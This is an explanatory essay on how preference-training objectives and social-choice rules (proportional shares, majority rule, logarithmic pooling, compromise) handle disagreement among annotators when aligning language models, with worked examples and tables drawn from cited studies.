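Supervised training, a forward KL fit to the sampled opinions, came fairly close. DPO started from the supervised model and nearly tripled the distance. The researchers also tracked comparisons in which the chosen response expressed the least common opinion. In these comparisons, the DPO model's implied reward for the chosen response stayed below its reward for the rejected one, and the gap widened during training. Under GDPO, the implied reward for the chosen response rose relative to the rejected one for both common and uncommon opinions.

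However, the text doesn't always follow the stated opinion. In the US test, GPT-4o judged that only 58% of GDPO's responses contained the opinion the model had just given, compared with 47% for DPO. GDPO also needs an opinion label for every training response, which most preference datasets lack.

Forward KL alone can produce a good match to the true distribution of answers if the training data are varied enough. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained three models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, on tasks with many acceptable outputs, including individuals' survey answers, subjective ratings, poems and random numbers. They used the usual supervised loss, computed only on the outputs. They then compared the models' answer probabilities with the true distributions in seven other datasets, most of them human opinions or ratings. Spectrum tuning improved the match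 over the pretrained models in 10 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, made no clear difference in 10 and worsened it in one. The developers' own instruction-tuned versions matched worse than the pretrained models in 20 of the 21.

Further runs separate the effect of the data from that of the loss. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the square of the distance, averaged over models and datasets:

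| Model | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.083 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.228 |
| Pretrained, then spectrum tuning | 0.069 |
| Instruction-tuned, then spectrum tuning | 0.069 |
| Pretrained, then a tenth of the spectrum data | 0.086 |
| Pretrained, then the same amount of data on knowledge and skills | 0.111 |

The last two rows have the same loss, format and amount of data, and differ only in the target. The model trained on questions testing knowledge and skills moved further from the human distributions. Forward KL therefore doesn't preserve minority answers unless the training data contain such answers. The fourth row shows that spectrum tuning can reverse the damage from instruction tuning, even on datasets that weren't used for spectrum tuning. Instruction tuning had probably made the less common answers even rarer without erasing what the model had learned about them.

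The method can't yet replace ordinary chat training. The tuned models generally did worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard tests whose questions have a single correct answer, and they often failed to follow specific requests such as a word limit.

### Combining groups when the model answers

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and works only when the model answers. For each survey question and country, the method asks a language model to choose relevant traits, such as age or religion. It then builds groups from public statistics on those traits, writes several perspectives for each group and predicts how someone with each perspective would answer. It takes the arithmetic average of these predictions, first within each group and then across groups, so the method is a linear pool of imagined respondents.

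The test set has 28,763 question-country pairs, drawn from 2,088 questions. In 56.8% of the pairs, no answer had more than 60% support. Wu and colleagues say these pairs have no clear majority, even if one answer had 55% support. The figure was 41.8% for a subset about health and the environment. Such disagreement is therefore common in opinion surveys, though many requests to a chatbot aren't about opinions.

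Across four models, the method reduced the distance from the survey answers by 13% to 25% compared with an earlier method that combines models of different communities. Most of the benefit depended on variation within groups. In a test with one model, the distance from real subgroups' answers was 0.27 with several perspectives per group and 0.38 with only one.

Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by population. With Qwen2.5-7B, the distance was 0.268 with equal weights and 0.275 with population weights. Population weights would give the exact answer if the predictions and group sizes were right, but Wu and colleagues found that predictions tended to be less accurate for larger groups, so population weights gave more influence to the worse predictions. The group sizes are also rough, because the method multiplies the shares for each trait as if age,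 religion and education were independent. Equal weights therefore helped by correcting for prediction errors, and the result is no reason to think that small groups deserve more influence.

A third scheme, which weights each group by one minus its population share, gave almost the same results as equal weights. This is expected, because with about 32 groups per pairing, most shares are small, so most groups get nearly the same weight.

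### Why success on one measure can be failure on another

These experiments use different measures of success. Yao, Sorensen and Wu measure how well a model matches the distribution of a population's answers. Halpern measures agreement with annotators on pairs of responses. A developer might instead want to raise the worst-off group's score, which none of the experiments reports directly.

An example from Kim and colleagues shows how these aims conflict. A third of annotators rank three responses 1, 2, 3, a third rank them 2, 1, 3, and a third rank them 3, 1, 2. Suppose everyone values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.6 and their last at 0. Developers train a set of reward models, draw one at random for each question and give the response it ranks first:

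| Rankings in the set of reward models | Share of answers 1, 2, 3 | Pairwise error | Total variation from first choices | Value to the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the three groups' own rankings, equally weighted | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| two thirds 1, 2, 3 and one third 3, 2, 1 | 67%, 0%, 33% | 0 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| only 1, 2, 3 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The second set is perfectly calibrated on every pair, yet it never gives the response that a third of annotators like best. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest asking annotators to choose the best of several responses. The third set does worst on both measures of fit but best for the worst-off group, because response 1 is nobody's last choice. If people valued their second choice at only 0.2, equal shares would be better for the worst-off group, since they would give every group 0.4,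 while always giving response 1 would leave two groups with 0.2.

### Changing only the direction

No published experiment seems to change only the direction of the divergence while keeping the annotator groups fixed. The closest is a comparison by Slocum and colleagues that uses f-DPO, an extension of DPO introduced in the 2023 paper *Beyond Reverse KL*. f-DPO replaces DPO's reward, β log(π/π_ref), with β f′(π/π_ref), where f is the function that defines the divergence. For reverse KL, this is the usual logarithm plus a constant that cancels when two responses are compared. For forward KL, it is −β π_ref/π, which falls steeply as a response becomes rare.

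Slocum and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on the Anthropic HH dataset at seven settings ranging from reverse KL to forward KL, with β fixed at 0.1. They measured the variety and quality of the model's answers. The dataset doesn't record annotators' demographics, so the comparison can't show whose preferences the trained models retained.

They also tested soft preference learning, their method with a separate entropy weight, on political views. They collected 32 answers to each of 60 statements and had another model rate how far each answer agreed with the statement. Doubling the entropy weight made the ratings more varied than under ordinary DPO. They didn't compare the spread of views with that of any population.

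More variety is also worse for someone who asks only once. On easy school mathematics problems, a 10% increase in the entropy weight lowered accuracy on a single attempt from 34% to 24%. On the hardest problems, the same increase raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts from 49% to 58%.

A direct test of direction would also have to separate it from penalty strength, because the same β doesn't have the same effect in both directions. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and the policy can match any target. These are the probabilities of the minority's response at the optimum:

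| Penalty | When 30% prefer it | When 10% prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | 0.02% | about 1 in 3.5 billion |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.3 | 5.6% | 0.07% |
| Forward KL, β = 0.1 | 5.6% | 2.2% |

If researchers compared only the first and last rows, they might credit forward KL with a benefit that a stronger reverse KL penalty would also provide. The 30% minority gets the same probability in the second and third rows, but the 10% minority gets about 30 times as much under forward KL. Researchers could adjust the two penalties until they give the same result on one known split, then compare them on other splits.

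## Which rule can be justified, and for which disagreements

The mathematics links each divergence to a way of combining people's views, but it gives no reason to prefer one way over another. Pettigrew, who proved some of these links for degrees of belief, says that they support no philosophical conclusion on their own but can extend an independent argument. For instance, if developers have good reason to give groups proportional shares, the mathematics supports using forward KL to the annotators' answers. Much of the relevant work on such reasons is in political philosophy.

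It also depends on what people disagree about. Suppose annotators split 70/30 on each of three prompts:

- "Do antibiotics cure a cold?" Most say no, which is correct, because viruses cause colds.
- "Write a short poem about autumn." Most like poems that rhyme, and the rest prefer free verse.
- "Should the law let doctors help terminally ill patients die?" Most say yes.

A mistake, a difference in taste and a difference in moral conviction can all produce the same split in the labels, so a training objective that uses only the labels treats them alike.

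### Equal influence over many answers

The case for proportional shares has four premises:

1. The people whose judgments count have equal standing.
2. They disagree about values, and nobody can show that one side is mistaken.
3. The model answers similar questions many times, so different answers can follow different people's views.
4. When people with equal standing disagree in this way, each should have the same expected influence over the answers.

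If all four hold, 30% of the people should expect to determine 30% of the answers.

The fourth premise is the most contentious, and its best defence comes from work on lottery voting. Amar (1984), in *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, proposed electing legislators by drawing one ballot at random in each district, so that a candidate with 60% of the votes has a 60% chance of winning. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, extends the idea to group decisions in general, where it is the same rule as random dictatorship. Saunders imagines a society where three quarters of people care only about cost and one quarter care about beauty, and the two groups repeatedly disagree over matters such as street cleaning and tree planting. Over four decisions, majority rule gives the larger group its way every time. Tossing a coin would give each group two decisions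 on average, which seems too many for a quarter of the population. Drawing a vote at random would give the larger group three decisions and the smaller group one, on average.

Amar's version of lottery voting gives only limited support to random answers, because Amar thinks it works only for choosing representatives, who then debate and decide policy. The nearest equivalent in training is to choose the annotators by lot, which does not determine how to combine their labels.

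Saunders argues that equal votes don't guarantee equal influence, in reply to the objection that majority voting also treats people equally by giving everyone one vote. If five people out of nine always vote together, the other four never affect the outcome. Drawing a vote at random gives all nine the same chance of deciding it. This is a good reply when the same people keep losing, but it is much weaker when the losing side changes.

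Another objection is that a user who asks once sees only one answer, whatever the proportions. Suppose every user belongs to the 70% or the 30% and wants the answer their own group favours. Majority rule satisfies 70% of users, while proportional shares satisfy 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. Saunders accepts this kind of loss. In an example with groups of five and three people and eight decisions, people get their way 40 times under majority rule and 34 times under proportional division, but proportional division lets everyone get their way sometimes. Users would have a similar experience only if they asked a model many contested questions.

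Answers drawn at random can also contradict each other. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) lists inconsistent behaviour as a possible concern about using feedback from diverse people. Saunders suggests taking a single vote on decisions that only make sense together. A model could similarly draw one perspective per conversation and keep to it.

Proportionality doesn't require chance, however. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) studies fixed rules that rank options by a weighted sum of their features. It calls a rule individually proportional if the rule agrees with each group on a fraction of pairs at least as large as the group's share of the population. Suppose 70% of people care only about how brief a response is and 30% only about how warm it is, and that pairs of responses differ in every combination of the two equally often. A rule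 that gives warmth half the weight of brevity agrees with the first group on about 85% of pairs and with the second on about 65%. Both figures can exceed the groups' shares because the groups disagree on only half the pairs. A model that followed this rule would give the same answer to a prompt every time, and the minority would get its way on some prompts rather than in some samples.

The hardest objection to proportional shares concerns cruel views. If 5% of annotators favour answers that demean an ethnic group, the model would produce such an answer one time in twenty. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers. Saunders offers two remedies. One is to remove options that violate people's rights, as a court strikes down unjust laws. The other is to require a minimum level of support, such as 10%. Removing such options is better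 targeted, because a 10% threshold would exclude a small, harmless religious minority but admit a cruel view with 15% support.

But a rights filter needs a standard that doesn't come from counting preferences. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues for such a standard. It treats preferences as evidence about how a model should behave, but argues that alignment also needs a way to tell legitimate pluralism from preventable harm. On this view, proportional shares should at most be used to divide weight among the answers that pass the filter. Majority rule needs the same filter, because a majority can support a cruel answer.

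### When the majority should decide

Defenders of majority rule usually argue that it treats all voters alike, responds to individual votes, and tends to be accurate when a question has a correct answer. The first two reasons reflect the conditions in May's theorem. Saunders points out that lottery voting satisfies both in a looser sense, since no voter or option has an advantage and an extra vote always raises an option's chance of winning. The first two reasons therefore don't clearly favor majority rule over a lottery.

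Accuracy justifies following the majority, at least for the question about antibiotics. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each annotator has a 70% chance of being right, a majority of 25 is right about 98% of the time, compared with 70% for an annotator drawn at random. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 15% of the time, and the random annotator does better. Popular misconceptions violate both of the theorem's conditions, because most people are wrong about them and people who picked up the same mistake aren't independent.

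Steingrüber and Baum (2025) caution in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that a panel of experts could use the same theorem, so it doesn't by itself favour asking the public. They add that the theorem assumes a correct answer exists, and people who want a democratic procedure for moral questions often want it because they are unsure one does.

On some questions, a minority of annotators is better placed to know the answer. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a paper on labelling hate speech, reports an argument that majority labels may be systematically wrong when the people a statement targets are a minority of the annotators. Whether a remark demeans someone may depend on connotations that outsiders don't recognise.

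A better argument for majority rule on questions of value depends on alliances shifting from prompt to prompt. Suppose every prompt splits people 70/30, and each person has a 70% chance of being in the majority each time. Everyone then gets their way 70% of the time under majority rule and 58% of the time under a lottery, so everyone should prefer majority rule. Saunders agrees that majority rule is probably better in such conditions and recommends lottery voting only when a persistent minority would otherwise have no influence.

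The choice between majority rule and proportional shares therefore depends largely on whether the same annotators lose on prompt after prompt. Some evidence suggests they do. In the five-country study of values, many people were more traditional or more concerned with security than every model, on scales that covered dozens of prompts. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes annotators' safety judgments with readable rules. For most demographic groups, it found rules that identify content the group considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. A model trained on majority labels wouldn't learn these concerns. But neither result shows how often a given group loses overall.

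Minorities in a legislature can also bargain. Amar describes pluralism as promising that each group can give way on less important issues to win on the ones it cares about most. Annotators label responses separately and cannot make such deals, so a persistent minority among them has less protection than one in a legislature. Saunders argues that adding a rights filter to majority rule does not protect minorities well enough, because a group can keep all its basic rights and still lose every ordinary decision.

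### Shared evidence and strong objections

There are two arguments for the logarithmic pool, the weighted geometric mean of people's probabilities. It handles shared evidence consistently, and it gives a low probability to responses that some people strongly oppose.

The first is external Bayesianity, a name that *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) credits to Madansky in 1964. Suppose two equally weighted people give a claim probabilities of 80% and 20%, then see evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Updating multiplies each person's odds by four, which gives about 94% and 50%.

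| Order | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| Update, then pool | 80% | 72% |
| Pool, then update | 80% | 80% |

Under the linear pool, whoever decides when to combine the opinions can change the result. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2020) notes that one can therefore read the property as a protection against manipulation.

Getting the same result whether pooling comes before or after updating matters only if people agree on how strongly the evidence bears on the question. Genest assumes this agreement, as a common likelihood, when deriving the logarithmic pool. Two people with different priors about a drug can still agree that a trial result is four times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. People with different values often have no such common factor. One annotator might like a law more on learning that it would reduce public spending, and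 another might like it less. There is then no common update to apply before or after pooling, so the argument's first premise fails.

The logarithmic pool's vetoes can be an advantage when people have different information, although Baccelli and Stewart report that researchers usually consider them a major defect. Suppose a parcel arrived on one of four days, all equally likely at first. One person learns that it came on Monday or Tuesday, and another learns that it came on Tuesday or Wednesday. Together they know it was Tuesday. The logarithmic pool gives Tuesday 100%. The linear pool gives Tuesday only 50% and gives Monday and Wednesday 25% each, even though one person has ruled out Wednesday and the other has ruled out Monday. Baccelli and Stewart prove that the logarithmic pool matches Bayesian reasoning in settings like this, where everyone starts from the same prior and learns only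 true information.

A veto based on moral conviction needs a different justification. Baccelli and Stewart quote the economist Robert Aumann, who thought that reconciling people's probabilities makes sense as a way to exchange information, but not when the differences are "innate". Even on the antibiotics question, a veto may not add information, because an annotator can be certain and wrong. Suppose 70% of annotators correctly say no and are 90% sure, and the other 30% say yes and are 99.9% sure. The logarithmic pool gives the correct answer a probability of only 37%, while the linear pool gives it 63%.

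A defender could reply that people who feel strongly often have more to lose. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that power should be proportional to people's stakes in a decision. They think this expresses equal respect better than equal votes do, because equal votes let people who are barely affected overrule those who are greatly affected. Suppose 60 people would each gain 1 unit of well-being from a policy and 40 would each lose 2. Weighting votes by stakes gives 60 for and 80 against, so the policy fails. They prove that if everyone votes according to their interests, this kind of weighting always picks the option with the higher total well-being. Their proof also allows extra priority for the worst off. Weighting by stakes also avoids majority cycles, because a total always puts the options in a consistent order.

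The logarithmic pool would do something similar if log probabilities measured stakes. But Brighouse and Fleurbaey define stakes as effects on a person's interests, and they say that feeling strongly about an issue is not enough. A terminally ill patient who is torn about assisted dying has far more at stake than a healthy annotator with a firm opinion, yet the logarithmic pool would give the annotator more influence. Weighting votes by stakes is also controversial. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby object to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's criterion and defend one based on personal autonomy instead.

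Developers can take strong objections seriously without adopting the logarithmic pool for everything. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* suggests adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to those learned from majority labels. Because these rules can only make content count as more unsafe, each group in effect gets a veto, but only over safety judgments. This seems reasonable for threats or slurs that the majority doesn't recognise. It would be harder to defend if a group considered all criticism of its religion unsafe.

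### Answers that most people can accept

The argument for compromise is that many people have to share one model, and somebody who gets a tolerable answer has less to complain about than somebody who gets one they reject. So if nearly everyone can accept some response, the model should give it, even if it is nobody's favourite. Reward models fitted to vote percentages tend to work this way because they rank responses by Borda score, and Halpern and colleagues add that these models rank polarising responses lower.

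People usually complain that compromises are bland, but a compromise can also fail outright. Saunders gives the example of a project that people want to fund fully or not at all, because half the money would pay for something useless. A poem that rhymes in alternate verses might please neither the readers who want rhyme nor those who don't. Compromise works when people prefer answers closer to their own ideal, because the middle is then everyone's second choice and a fairly good one.

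A model that aims for moderate answers also depends on who its annotators are, since an answer can look moderate just because the people who would object to it are missing. The older of two conceptions of the American jury that Amar describes carried the same risk. Under this "key man" system, officials handpicked jurors for their moderation and wisdom, and in practice selected too few people who were poor, nonwhite, young, old or female. Many jurisdictions later replaced it with a random cross-section of the community.

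The best reply is to check whether people accept the compromise. Rankings can't show this, so developers would have to ask annotators which responses they approve of, as the Nash welfare rule allows.

### The three prompts compared

Here is what each rule would do with the three prompts, assuming a 70/30 split:

| Rule | Antibiotics and colds | Poem about autumn | Assisted dying |
|---|---|---|---|
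| Proportional shares | wrong 30% of the time | rhymes 70% of the time | yes 70% of the time, no 30% |
| Majority rule | always right, because the majority is | always rhymes | always yes |
| Logarithmic pool | right, unless the mistaken are very sure | depends on how much each group dislikes the other form | a very sure minority can prevail |
| Compromise | vague or falsely balanced | possibly a poem nobody likes | sets out both sides |

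For the factual question, proportional shares have no justification, since the second premise fails. A user with a cold doesn't benefit from a fair chance of being told something false. Majority rule is better, but only as an indirect way to find out what is true, and checking medical evidence would be better still. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, who otherwise reject extra votes for experts, allow that the better informed may deserve more power when people have the same interests and differ only in knowledge.

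The choice of rule matters little for the poem, because a user who dislikes rhyme can ask for another version. Preferences about rhyme, length and tone probably also divide people along different lines, so the same people are less likely to be in the minority every time. This favours the majority's choice as a default. Someone might still prefer proportional shares because they value variety in poetry, but that reason is literary and doesn't concern fairness.

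The argument from equal influence was designed for cases like the question about assisted dying. The disagreement is about values, and people who oppose assisted dying on religious grounds may well be outvoted on many related prompts. But a model that randomly tells seven in ten users yes and the rest no seems a poor adviser. A response that sets out the main arguments serves both supporters and opponents better, provided they accept it as fair.

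Proportional shares make more sense when a model has to choose one approach and a compromise would have little value. Suppose a user mentions a death in the family and nothing else. The model has to decide whether to offer religious condolences, and including a little religion might please nobody. Over many such conversations, it could use each approach in proportion to the number of people who want it. The linear pool is also easier to justify when a researcher uses a model to predict a survey, because matching the population's answers is then a matter of accuracy and requires no argument about fairness.

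Most real answers mix these cases. A response about assisted dying contains facts about existing laws, choices about tone and a position on the moral question. For this reason, Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and using a different method for each. Where annotators have authority to decide, Coyne treats majority rule as a starting point, partly because people who lose one vote may win others. That reason weakens if the same people keep losing.

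### Who has standing

The arguments from equal standing assume that annotators' views count because of the people they represent. Many annotators are contractors hired for their skill or availability, which doesn't give them a right to decide how a model treats millions of others.

According to Coyne, annotators have some authority of their own only if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the developers agree to treat their decisions as binding. The wording of the task also matters. Annotators who are asked "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" are making a decision, but those who are asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" are giving evidence about other people, so their labels are weak grounds for claiming that the public chose the result.

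Weighting can partly correct for a mismatch between the annotators' views and the population's. If 10% of annotators hold a view that 30% of the population holds, developers can count each of those annotators' labels three times and scale the others down, which gives the view a 30% share of the linear pool. But weighting can't add a view that no annotator holds, and it assumes that the few annotators who hold an underrepresented view represent everyone who shares it.

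It also requires deciding which population to represent. Sorensen and colleagues raise this question for general models such as ChatGPT but leave it open. Representing only users would leave out other people affected by a model's responses, such as the targets of a hateful joke. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give some power to everyone with a stake in the decision and to no one else. Children and future generations can't represent themselves, so trustees would hold their share. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* proposes using social choice theory to decide whose input to collect as well as how to combine it, but any vote on whose input to collect would need an initial list of voters.

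Steingrüber and Baum question whether the public should have any authority over a model's norms. They point out that RLHF makes a model follow certain norms, which either experts or the public could supply. The case for the public starts from reasonable disagreement. Nobody can prove that a model's norms are correct, but giving everyone affected a say might make the norms legitimate. Steingrüber and Baum cite Gabriel and Keeling's worry that aligning AI with a particular moral outlook could amount to "unjust value imposition or even domination".

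Steingrüber and Baum argue that proponents who use that worry to justify a democratic procedure have to show that a model's alignment can coerce users, that this coercion would be illegitimate, and that a democratic procedure would cure it while relying on experts could not. Coercion is difficult to show if users can easily switch to a model with different values, but easier if one company dominates the market. Steingrüber and Baum suggest safeguards against monopoly alongside a mixture of expert judgment and public input.

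### Whether to aggregate at all

Voting rules were developed for decisions that bind everyone, such as setting a tax rate. A language model can give different people different answers, or include several views in one answer, so a critic may doubt that combining annotators is necessary.

Sorensen and colleagues see the first option, adapting to the user, as a way to serve people whose values differ from the model's defaults. In the 70/30 example, it could in principle give every user their own group's answer, compared with 70% of users under majority rule and 58% under proportional shares. This is clearly better if annotators care only about the answers they get, but many people also care about the answers others get. Someone who thinks assisted dying is wrong may object if a model's answers encourage other people to consider it, even if the answers they get themselves never do.

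Adapting also requires knowing what the user wants, and a new user may have revealed nothing, so the model still needs a default. Guessing from a user's nationality or religion may reduce them to a stereotype, which Sorensen and colleagues list as a risk. They also note that developers would have to decide which perspectives a user may ask for, since few developers would allow hate speech. That decision applies to every user, so people who disagree about it still need a common rule.

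Presenting several views encourages users to deliberate. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it particularly for advice, because models often give confident but inconsistent advice that affects people's judgment. But presenting several views can also create false balance. An answer that presented "antibiotics cure colds" as one of two reasonable views would mislead people more than an answer that gave only the majority view. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, though they add that the models of 2024 did this poorly.

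People can still disagree about which views a balanced answer should include, in what order and at what length. If a third of an answer about assisted dying goes to opponents, somebody has chosen that share, much as a voting rule would. Annotators will also compare balanced answers with one another, and a reward model will combine those comparisons by the same rule as before.

Some choices can't be divided or personalised. If a user asks for help with something that might endanger other people, the model either helps or refuses, and those people could be harmed whatever the user prefers. An AI agent that books travel or edits a shared document also has to take one action. Developers need a rule for these cases even if they present several views or adapt to users everywhere else.
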